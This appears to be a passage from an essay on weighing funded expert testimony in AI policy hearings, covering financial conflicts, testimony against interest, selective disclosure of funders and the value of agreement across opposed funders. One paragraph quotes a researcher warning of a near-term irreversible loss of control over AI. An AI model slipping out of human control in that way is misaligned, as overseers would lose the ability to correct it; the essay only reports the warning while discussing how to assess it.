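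Money that arrives after a witness has formed a view can't explain how the view began, but it can make the view harder to abandon. If Bengio decided that the danger was overblown, he would have to tell LawZero's donors and staff. Russell would face a similar problem at Berkeley, and so would Adam Thierer at R Street if he came to favor licensing. "I thought this before anyone paid me" is therefore a good defense of a witness's original judgment but a weaker defense of their current one. Committees could ask such witnesses what evidence would change their minds, and whether they have changed their minds about anything important since the money arrived.

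Employees who speak against their employers are informative for the same reason as Hinton. AI company employees did this when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*, since slower research could cost their employers a lot of money. But *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for the means to slow down later, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, so junior staff can't have thought that signing would end their careers. A coordinated slowdown might even benefit companies that are already ahead. The letter still counts as testimony against interest, but less strongly than a resignation does.

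In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A committee could ask him Walton's questions, as it could anyone else, starting with who pays him now and whether his warning rests on evidence that others can check.

### When every witness has a funder

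Suppose the lawmaker in the example hears two experts, one chosen by a funder who wants the claim believed and the other by a funder who wants it denied, and each testifies as their funder wants. If the two are equally slanted, their testimony cancels out and the lawmaker is back at 20 percent.

Now suppose the lawmaker has read an exposé about the first funder only. They ignore the first expert and treat the second as independent, so their estimate falls to about 6 percent. Because they knew about only one side's funding, they are worse informed than if they had heard neither expert. This could easily have happened at the March 2024 House hearing, because Brookings publishes its donors' names and R Street doesn't.

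Treating both sides alike avoids this error but doesn't show the lawmaker who is right. The most useful evidence for that is agreement between people whose funders disagree. If the second expert concedes the claim, their combined testimony should raise the estimate to 60 percent, higher than one independent expert's testimony could.

At a House hearing in May 2025, Amba Kak, whose institute refuses company money, and Marc Bhargava, whose firm invests in AI companies, both opposed leaving AI without guardrails. Bhargava also preferred a single national framework, which would suit his firm's investments, so members had reason to discount that preference. They had much less reason to discount his warning about having no guardrails.
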